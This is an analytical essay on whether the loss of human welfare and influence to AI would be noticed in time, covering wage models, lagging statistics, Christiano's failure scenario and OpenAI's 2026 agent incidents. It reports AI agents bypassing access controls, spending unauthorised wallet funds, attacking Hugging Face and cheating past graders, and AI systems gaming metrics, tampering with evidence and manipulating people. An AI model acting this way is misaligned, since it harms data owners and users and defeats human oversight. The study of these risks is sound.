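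The end of a boom could still produce a warning, though a late one. Suppose growth drops from 10% to 5% after year 12 while the human share of output keeps shrinking at 7%. People's consumption begins to fall in year 13, when they receive only a quarter of output. If they act only once they are poorer than at the start, they wait more than eleven more years, and their share falls to about 11%.

The simple formula can also make people look better off than they are. It values consumption at the average price of everything the economy makes, including chips and data centres. Suppose households spend 30% of their budget on housing, food and energy, and competition from AI doubles the price of these goods relative to everything else. Their old basket now costs 30% more, which cancels almost all of the 31% gain. A cost-of-living index based on what households buy would show this earlier than GDP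 would.

### What economic models predict for wages

Most people depend mainly on their pay, so a fall in wages would hurt them even if owners of capital were doing well. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into many tasks that differ in complexity. Machines gradually take on more complex tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when they can do all of them. The tasks complement each other, so plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and at first wages rise. But if automation moves faster than firms can build up capital, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, labor is no longer scarce, and an hour of it earns only what the equivalent machine would.

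Their simulations show how much the speed matters:

- If firms automate a constant 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace.
- If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
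- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse early but start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up.

The starting values in these simulations imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5 in the collapse, a drop of roughly 64%. But the model has a single representative household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so its income keeps growing through capital when wages stop growing. In a real country, families without capital would feel the collapse immediately, while average income might never show it.

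Korinek and Suh also find that workers fare worse when production depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. When such a resource accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario. But a society could keep labor scarce and wages growing by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less pessimistic about wages but equally pessimistic about the labor share. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute (computing resources), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Firms then automate all "bottleneck" work, meaning work without which growth would stall. Humans may keep some "supplementary" work, possibly in hospitality or the arts, because the economy can grow without more of it.

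In this economy, the cost of compute caps what a person can earn. If an AI system could do a bookkeeper's annual work for 50,000, no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than that. Compute keeps growing but the caps do not, so labor's share of output goes to zero. This can happen without any worker taking a pay cut. For example, if total wages stay at 60 while output rises from 100 to 1,000, labor's share drops from 60% to 6%.

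Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much in total. He notes that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so some could still end up much worse off.

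This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI contains people but no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without machines would earn 0.5, the same wage they earn after the collapse. Present-day wages are higher partly because people work with a lot of equipment, and Restrepo's guarantee doesn't cover that part of their pay.

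The warning depends on how the transition unfolds. If compute is the scarce input, Restrepo expects a gradual path on which total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, firms automate each kind of work as soon as they learn how, and particular groups suddenly lose income. The second path is harder on workers but gives a government that monitors individual occupations much more evidence to act on.

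Wages can also rise because the labor share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity

$$w = \lambda\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $\lambda$ the labor share and $Y/L$ output per hour of labor. If automation cuts the labor share from 60% to 55% but raises output per hour from 100 to 120, the wage rises from 60 to 66. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on how much capital there is per worker. Above that level, more automation raises wages, and below it, more automation lowers them.

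They estimate that the labor share was above this level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share was associated with about 2.4% higher wages, and the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But they would expect a falling share to lower wages if it fell because firms gained market power or extracted rents. Their data are also weak evidence about what happens near full automation, because they come from decades when machines still required many people to work alongside them.

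### The assumption that separates the models

The predictions differ mainly because only some of the models assume that growth will always depend on work that AI cannot do, or can do only at a prohibitive cost. In those models, that work stays scarce and people can earn a lot by doing it. In the others, the price of machine work eventually sets the price of human work.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes this assumption and gets a different result. Many physical skills are much harder for machines than reasoning, so Bara supposes that AI can never do some essential physical task. In a simple version where physical and cognitive work each contribute half of output, the labor share settles at 50% and wages grow along with the economy. The labor share also stays positive if compute stops growing before it can replace people in the physical work.

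If physical work is very expensive but possible to automate, and compute keeps growing, the labor share still goes to zero, but later. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are very rough. The example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would delay both dates by about 35 years.

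Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, frames the disagreement as a threshold in how easily AI can substitute for labor. Better AI raises wages below that threshold and lowers them above it. Yango puts the threshold well above standard estimates of this ease of substitution, which supports the view that wages will rise. But those estimates can only describe how past technology replaced labor, and the disagreement is about whether AI will be a much closer substitute.

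People could lose some of their influence even if labor's share of income stayed stable. In Bara's most favourable case, people earn half of all income by doing physical work, while AI does all the cognitive work. If that included choosing what to build, whom to hire and how to invest, people would be well paid but make fewer of the decisions.

### Whether lost wages would drag output down

One objection is that workers are also customers. If firms replace them with AI, they will have less money to buy what firms make. Sales and output should then fall, and everyone should notice well before people lose control over AI.

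*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that such a loss is possible even when every firm sees it coming. With the paper's illustrative values, a firm that replaces a worker earning 50,000 with AI saves 35,000. The worker's lost spending costs the whole sector 17,500 in sales, but if ten equal firms share the market, the firm that made the cut loses only 1,750 of this. Each firm therefore automates. With very many firms, each automates at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly, so owners lose profits and workers lose wages. In terms of the timing condition, this is a failure of correction, because everyone knows about the harm and its cause but no firm can fix it alone. In the model, only a tax on automation removes the excess.

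*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) includes lost demand in a stress test of the US economy. Lower wages reduce spending, weaker sales reduce profits, and firms then automate faster to cut costs. AI also creates new tasks that need people, which counteracts this. In the scenario with rapid AI progress and no policy response, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

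This would be a welfare warning, but it might not show up in GDP, because in Chen's scenario higher productivity could make up for the lost demand. GDP, productivity and company earnings could all look healthy while households cut back, so a government that relied on those figures would underestimate the trouble.

The stress test also does not show that consumption is likely to fall. Chen ran 2,000 simulations with varied assumptions. In the median simulation, new tasks absorb the displaced workers. Only about 14% of the simulations produce a severe crisis, in which demand falls short by more than 30%. The model also allows for the possibility that AI lowers prices, which would let people buy more with the same pay.

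The results depend a lot on how much owners spend. Chen assumes that workers spend 85% of their income and owners 15%. If the labor share fell from 56% to 40%, consumption would drop from 54% of output to 43%, and output would have to grow by 26% to keep consumption level. Chen acknowledges that published estimates of owners' spending are nearer 30% to 40%. At 35%, output would need to grow by only about 15%. An economy growing by 10% a year would grow that much in under two years, while one growing by 3% would need almost five, so here too the warning is clearest when growth is slow.

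### Who else could supply the demand

Owners of capital are the most obvious replacement for workers as customers. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models this in a local economy. If owners spend no larger a share of their income locally than workers do, their spending changes the size of the demand problem but does not remove it. The problem can disappear if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs, but jobs in another region don't help because the workers' spending leaves with them. The loss is less clear for a whole country, since money that leaves one town or industry may be spent in another.

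Firms can also buy from each other. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once human thinking no longer limits production, physical capital will, which would give firms a strong reason to invest in computers and robots. If households buy 68 of every 100 units of output, about the current US figure, and cut their spending by 10%, an extra 7 units of investment in data centres, power stations and robots would keep total output from falling. People would consume less, and most of the new equipment might serve other machines.

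In the longer run, AI systems could become customers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots that gain legal personhood and become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Stock markets come to depend on industries in which robots serve robots, so rising share prices become a less and less reliable guide to how people are doing. This scenario is fictional and would require large legal changes. But AI systems could have a similar effect without legally owning anything, if they controlled companies' spending and put most of it into more computing.

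Governments could replace lost wages with transfers. In Chen's rapid scenario, a large programme that begins within six months keeps the labor share above 40%, whereas with no response it falls towards zero. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income raises living standards at the bottom but leaves firms' incentive to automate unchanged. A country that paid one could therefore prevent the fall in consumption that would have served as a warning, while firms kept handing work to AI at the same rate.

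## Whether a decline in welfare would be seen

If AI makes people worse off while they can still act, the detection lag depends on how soon someone records the decline, publishes it and distinguishes it from normal fluctuations in the figures. The figures must also keep reflecting how people live, which is harder if AI systems are working to improve the figures themselves.

### Wages, deaths and life satisfaction

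Figures on real wages (pay adjusted for prices) and consumption (what households buy) come out quickly. The US government publishes average real hourly earnings about two weeks after each month ends, and consumer spending about two weeks after that. Its main survey of household incomes, which shows how people in the middle and at the bottom are doing, is slower. Each year's results come out the following September, so if incomes began to fall in January 2027, the survey would first show it in September 2028.

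The figures that come out fastest are mostly averages, which can improve while people become worse off. If five people earn 20 an hour and five earn 40, the average wage is 30. If AI then replaces four of the lower-paid workers, the average among those who still have jobs rises to about 37, although nobody got a raise. Total consumption can also hide losses, because rich households account for a large part of it.

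AI could also raise recorded consumption without helping anyone. If an AI sales agent talks a pensioner into buying insurance she doesn't need, the purchase counts towards consumption just as a useful one would. Real wages are harder to inflate because workers can see what they are paid, but calculating them requires a price index. If AI sellers charge each customer a different price, statisticians may collect prices lower than the ones most people pay, and so overstate real wages.

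Death records cover nearly everyone in rich countries. US health officials publish provisional counts of all deaths within weeks and of overdose deaths after about four months, while final figures by cause take roughly a year. The counts are hard to fake because relatives, undertakers and pension funds each learn of a death separately. Recorded causes of death are easier to distort, and measures of health care are much easier. An AI system with a target for shorter hospital waiting lists could meet it by sending patients back to their family doctors for another test. Death rates also don't capture harm that makes life worse without shortening it, and slow diseases affect them only years later.

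Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked this since 2011 and publishes results within months. The answers can reflect harms that don't appear in data on income or deaths. But people get used to their circumstances, and someone can be satisfied with a life they have little power to change. AI could also influence the answers directly. A companion app that soothes a lonely user every evening might raise their rating from 5 to 7 while they stop seeing friends.

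Small declines in satisfaction are hard to separate from chance. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and a survey questions $n$ different people each year. Statisticians would usually want the difference between two years to exceed

$$1.96 \times 2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

before they called it real. With 1,000 people, that is about 0.18 points. If satisfaction falls by 0.03 points a year, they need about six years to see it. With 100,000 people the threshold is about 0.018, and the next year's survey should be enough. But if the decline affects only a group that makes up 1% of the population, even the large survey reaches just 1,000 of its members, and the wait is six years again.

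### A rise in deaths that took sixteen years to find

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among middle-aged non-Hispanic white Americans had risen between 1999 and 2013. *Deaths of Despair*, a review of later research, describes their study as the first to document this reversal after decades of improvement. The rise came mainly from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol. *The U-Shaped Curve of Health Inequalities Over the 20th and 21st Centuries* reports that the rise was greatest among people without a four-year degree.

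The rise was discovered about sixteen years after it began, even though officials had registered the deaths all along. One reason is probably that the national average looked fine. According to *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic*, life expectancy for the whole population levelled off only from 2011 and fell between 2014 and 2017.

A national average can hide a growing problem in one group for decades. Suppose two groups start with the same death rate, and the first is a tenth of the population. The rate rises by 2% a year in the first group and falls by 1.5% a year in the second. After ten years, the first group's death rate is 22% higher and the national rate is 10% lower. If both trends continued and the groups kept their relative sizes, the national rate would not start to rise for about 55 years.

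Even when the national figure does fall, one bad year is weak evidence of a lasting decline. *They're not mentally ill, their lives are just shit*, a study of a town in North East England, points out that life expectancy dropped in many rich countries in 2014–15 and recovered in most of them the year after. The United States and the UK were exceptions, but nobody could have known that from the first year's figures.

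Life satisfaction could have given an earlier signal. *Unpacking Psychological Vulnerabilities in Deaths of Despair* describes a long-running US survey in which life satisfaction dropped strongly among poorer adults between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. But researchers reported the drop only after Case and Deaton had published their findings. As late as 2024, Dowd, Doniec and colleagues wrote in *US exceptionalism?* that trends in midlife deaths outside the United States were less well understood.

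A lag this long would matter a great deal if human influence were shrinking at the same time. At the 7% yearly decline in the earlier example, the human share of output would drop from 60% to about 19% in sixteen years.

A decline caused by AI might be noticed sooner. Researchers now know to check subgroups as well as the national average, and software can search thousands of subgroups for trends that have changed direction. However, checking 1,000 groups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. AI might also hurt many groups at once, which would move the national average early.

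But nobody falsified the American death records, and no system had anything to gain from keeping the numbers low. A death is also much easier to count than a loss of influence over how a firm or a town is run. As far as anyone knows, the rise in deaths did not make it harder for Americans to respond once they learned of it. People died because of the delay, but it did not bring a point of no return any closer.

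### When the reports become the target

In Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a society in which powerful AI systems constantly work to make the figures look good. He argues that a system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result soon afterwards.

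Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and improving reported life satisfaction with helping someone live a good life. He expects companies eventually to make much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. In his scenario, investors own shares in these companies on paper, but their advisers mislead them into thinking their money is affecting the world.

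Suppose a city rewards its AI policing system for reducing reported burglaries. The system sends more patrols to the right streets, and burglaries fall. When it can't find more ways to prevent burglaries, it makes the reporting form longer, and reported burglaries fall again. An inspector notices and adds a victim survey to the target. The system then learns which reassuring messages, sent the week before the survey, make people least likely to mention a break-in. Each fix to the target works for a while, but the next one is harder to design.

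Christiano thinks people would keep up with such problems at first by recognising them, improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the repairs would become too complicated for people to reason about, so they would leave those to AI as well, again giving it goals they can measure. For example, the city might replace the inspector with an AI auditor and judge the auditor by how confident the mayor feels. Nobody would then have an independent way to find out how many homes burglars have entered.

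In this story, many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, and some push for reform. But they really are getting richer for a while, and even well-informed people can't tell whether the situation is good or bad. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it has gone badly wrong. Countries that slow down AI soon fall behind economically and militarily.

The essay describes a scenario and gives no data or probabilities. In the discussion beneath it, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. The loss of every independent check seems to be the weakest step in the scenario. A statistical office could send human interviewers to a few thousand random households each year and make sure that no AI system's reward depended on the answers. That would be cheap, and a measure stays informative for longer when nobody is trying to improve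 it. The interviewers would still miss anything that the households had been persuaded not to see.

### Harms that are hard to hide

People notice some harms without statistics, such as when their family has no food, shop shelves are empty, or they go to three funerals in a month. If AI harmed people in these ways, they would notice within days or weeks, whatever the official figures were.

People have often discovered bad optimisation by seeing its results. In the early years of computing, the mathematician George Dantzig had a machine work out the best diet for him, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could check each diet before eating it. If the system had also bought the food, he would have had less time to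 object, but he would still have noticed the error.

Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, suspected that AI systems would tamper with such evidence. For example, a system that people reward for good camera footage might interfere with the cameras. Christiano answered that most plausible ways of tampering involve intermediate stages that a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

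Christiano also accepts most of the reply about visible harm. He thinks people can probably build systems that really avoid killing anyone, and that footage of daily life would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Seeing the problem would require understanding complicated facts about the situation. So the reply covers starvation, violence, shortages and power cuts, and it makes a hidden collapse of living standards hard to believe. It does not cover a captured regulator, or a pension fund whose AI adviser has quietly stopped following its members' wishes while they still live comfortably.

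The period of misleading calm might also be short. Shulman thinks it would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agrees that the period could look brief to an onlooker, lasting perhaps a year before an open takeover. An income survey published nine months after the year it covers would then be almost useless as a warning, even if it were accurate.

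### Whether people notice that they are handing over judgement

People might feel that they were losing control of their own lives before any national statistic changed. The best evidence so far comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to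 "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column gives the rate of conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| Type of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
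|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at the rate found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

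Users mostly liked the affected conversations. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But it stayed above average among users who had taken on false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them.

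This makes detection harder, because the people who had been most misled had the least reason to complain. A company that relied on user ratings would tend to see such conversations as successes. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer and helps to train assistants. They had it choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts they had designed to elicit disempowering answers. Its choices barely changed the rate of such answers.

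The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, users may have become more open, or the newer models may have behaved differently. The study also covers only one company's assistant and assesses each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who regretted something a month later and never told Claude.

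This is only indirect evidence about how people feel, because they rated a conversation and nobody asked them whether they still felt in charge of their lives. The definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what matters for control over AI. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. They give the example of people relying on GPS instead of navigating by the stars. By that standard, every employee of a bank could be fully empowered even if none of them could approve a loan without AI.

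### What AI incidents reveal

Unlike a slow decline in welfare, an AI incident usually happens on a particular day and leaves a log. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian medicine spending. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked access to some information, the agent found a way round. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. The national cyber security centre heard five days after that, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor.

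Other cases took about as long. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 of them by mid-October, most from May or June. In one, on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim, weeks later, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026). Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

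OpenAI took two or three months to find these events, which is very fast compared with sixteen years. But they were separate events that broke a clear rule, and OpenAI was running the agents itself. A government that has only annual averages is therefore unlikely to be faster at detecting a harm that breaks no rule.

One case seems to resemble Christiano's scenario on a small scale. A model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The AI grading its work did not consistently object, and marked some of the model's responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes on OpenAI's agents, argues that a scoring program that doesn't detect cheating still rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

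OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The most recent of the 19 cases dates from 6 October, so the company found and published it within ten days. Detection may be getting faster, but this case doesn't show that it is, because a list drawn up in mid-October can include only those October incidents that were found quickly.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the slow loss of influence. OpenAI cautions that its reports don't show how often its models misbehave. More importantly, incidents are things that nobody authorised, so counting them would miss a loss of influence that happened entirely through steps people approved. The tax authority that replaced its assessors with AI would have no incidents to report, as long as the system followed every instruction. If AI systems went from 1 million delegated tasks a year to 100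 million, while the incident rate fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million, the number of incidents would drop from 100 to 50. Anyone who watched only that number would think the danger was receding, even though people had delegated 100 times as many tasks.

Incidents can give warning earlier than welfare figures. The Medicare breach made no Australian measurably poorer or sicker, but it led the prime minister to speak by phone with the head of OpenAI. It is less certain that such warnings will keep coming. Christiano thinks people may not manage a real response until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

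## Whether the harm could be traced to AI

OpenAI could establish that its own agent had got into the Medicare portal. A fall in wages or life satisfaction can't be traced to AI in the same way, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. If youth employment falls by 5%, AI may have caused none of the fall or all of it. AI may even have reduced employment by more than 5%, if employment would otherwise have grown.

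Researchers therefore look for people whom AI has affected less and use their experience to estimate what would have happened to everyone else without AI. Most of the evidence on jobs comes from these comparisons.

### Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI

Researchers start by scoring occupations for exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. One common set of scores uses an OpenAI model, GPT-4, to rate how easily language models could automate each task in an occupation. Other scores measure how often people use an AI assistant for those tasks. Bookkeepers and receptionists score high, and construction workers score low.

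Next, researchers sort the occupations into groups and choose a starting date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They measure how employment in each group has changed since then and subtract one change from the other. A recession that hits every group equally doesn't affect the difference. Other shocks hit some groups harder, so researchers also compare occupations that are similar in other ways, such as how sensitive they are to interest rates or how easily people can do them from home.

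Suppose a country has 2,000 young workers, half of them in exposed occupations.

| | Exposed: before → after | Less exposed: before → after | Gap in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate occupations | 800 → 720 (−10%) | 200 → 190 (−5%) | 5 points |
| Other occupations | 200 → 210 (+5%) | 800 → 880 (+10%) | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 → 930 (−7%) | 1,000 → 1,070 (+7%) | 14 points |

The exposed occupations employ 930 people, 13% fewer than the 1,070 they would employ if they had kept pace with the others. But the gap is only 5 points among graduate occupations and 5 points among the rest. The other 9 points of the overall 14-point gap arise because most exposed jobs need a degree and graduate jobs did worse in general.

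Whether to subtract those 9 points depends on why graduate jobs did worse, which the table does not show. If the reason is that students learned less during the pandemic, AI did not cause the 9 points and they should be subtracted. But if AI is particularly good at what universities teach, it caused some of them, and subtracting them hides part of the harm.

The method also assumes that the groups would have moved together without AI. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier years. If the exposed occupations were already falling behind by 1 point a year, about 3.5 of the 14 points would have appeared over three and a half years anyway.

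An employment gap between more and less exposed jobs can also appear without any overall loss of jobs. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 young workers, and 100 young people then take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Employment rises 10% in the less exposed group and falls 10% in the exposed group, which creates a gap of 20 percentage points even though all 2,000 people are working.

### Young workers in three countries

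Young people are a good test case because employers give them many of the routine tasks that AI now does well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US records from the payroll company ADP. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, covers hiring in France. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives the main figures from a Statistics Canada study that appeared shortly afterwards.

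| | What changed | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | More exposed jobs, compared with keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ages 22–25 | Number employed | −11% | +10% | 19% lower |
| France, ages 21–29 | New permanent hires | −28% | −8% | about 22% lower |
| Canada, ages 15–29 | Hiring rate | 3.2% → 3.0% | 4.0% → 3.3% | about 14% higher |

The American study follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It compares the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with the other three fifths. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between the groups,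 so someone who watched only wages would have missed the change.

Several details suggest that AI is a cause. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held up better where they use it to assist their own work. The link with automation weakens steadily with age. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states where they use it least.

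Other details suggest a cause besides AI. The raw gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. They think education could be either a rival explanation or the route by which AI causes harm, so they treat the two figures as a range.

The groups had also diverged before ChatGPT existed. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to other jobs in the first months of the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 put exposed jobs below their relative level in 2018 and 2019.

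The gap nearly disappears in a national survey by the US Census Bureau, and this is the hardest result to explain away. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights may account for some of the difference. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the payroll sample, which contains few small businesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

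In France, the fall in hiring was much less visible in the number of people at work. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the gap in permanent hiring between more and less exposed jobs was 20.8 points for people in their twenties and 3.8 points for those over 50. Employers do not seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since young people's hires under all contracts fell by 22% in exposed jobs and rose by 1% in the least exposed ones. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed jobs. If a group of employers used to hire 1,000 young people a year and lose 1,000, they would now hire about 717 and lose 770, so their staff would shrink by only 53 people in a year even though hiring had fallen by more than a quarter.

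The French researchers also compared some 6,000 firms, almost 600 of which reported intensive AI use in early 2026, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. Since late 2022, the trend in hiring young people had been worse at these firms than at the others, but their total employment had not fallen significantly in comparison. The researchers only have data on each firm's AI use from early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so they cannot tell whether AI use came before the fall in hiring. They also name higher interest rates, a correction in the technology sector and remote work as possible causes.

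Canadian employers hired fewer young people too, but hiring fell more in the jobs that AI threatens least. In Statistics Canada's analysis of labour force surveys going back to 2006, most of the recent changes either stayed within historical ranges or continued older trends. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers then. He also said he could not separate the effects of AI from those of other forces, including US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth.

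The choice of measure matters even within one country. The Bank of Canada also used the Labour Force Survey, but it looked at how easily unemployed people find work. It found that since 2019 finding work had become harder for workers in highly exposed occupations relative to others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal between the two groups. That period includes three years before ChatGPT's release, so this result does not establish whether AI was the cause either.

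Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the American gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Critics objected immediately, according to Fortune (2026), and in November 2026, four years after the release, researchers still disagreed about whether AI was responsible. For the timing condition, the detection lag was therefore at most 33 months, and the attribution lag had reached 15 months and was still growing. If the human share of output were shrinking by 7% a year, as in the earlier example, it would fall from 60% to about 45% in those four years.

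Most other harms would be harder to trace to AI. Payroll records come out monthly, list job titles, and span a well-known launch date. A slow decline in life satisfaction has none of these advantages, because a person's friendships and news sources are not scored for exposure to AI.

### Asking the employers

A more direct approach is to record the reasons companies give for their job cuts. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, says that the first redundancies attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT, the industries most exposed to it. A study cited by The Globe and Mail found that AI adoption led to fewer than 5% of US layoffs in one year. Counts based on employers' explanations could be too high or too low.

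Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in their staffing decisions. A firm that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that software has made it more efficient. The Globe and Mail noted that employers said they planned to slow hiring because of AI, although job figures did not yet show a link. It added that Amazon had acknowledged its cuts reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic.

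Employers also have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI, since doing so can anger staff and customers and may invite regulation. More importantly, a count of layoffs leaves out jobs that employers never fill, and both the American and the French studies find that the change came mainly through hiring. Suppose a call centre has 400 staff, of whom 60 leave each year, and it replaces only 20 of them because a chatbot handles the simpler calls. After two years it has 320 staff and has laid off nobody.

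Some job cuts are hard to classify even when the company is candid. HeadTopics mentions an Associated Press report that Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees while spending heavily on AI. Employees who accept a buyout are not laid off in the usual sense, and a company may cut staff to pay for AI rather than to have AI do their work.

Spending on AI can also distort comparisons between jobs with high and low exposure to AI. Construction has low exposure, so a boom in building data centres would raise employment in the low-exposure group and could widen the gap even if AI took no one's job.

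Employers' statements are still useful as leads. If a bank says AI replaced 300 clerks, an investigator can ask which software took over which tasks and check whether the clerks' work still gets done.

### When everyone uses AI

The exposure comparison measures the difference between AI's effects on two groups, and not its effect on either. If $E$ is the true percentage change AI causes in exposed jobs and $U$ the change it causes in the comparison group, then even a perfect study finds only

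$$E - U$$

Suppose AI at first lowers employment by 12% in exposed jobs and by 2% in the others. Researchers who compare the two groups find a gap of 10 points, close to the true 12% fall in exposed jobs. Later, AI systems and robots spread to almost all work and lower employment by 30% in both groups. The gap is now zero, and a government that relied on it would conclude that AI was no longer lowering employment.

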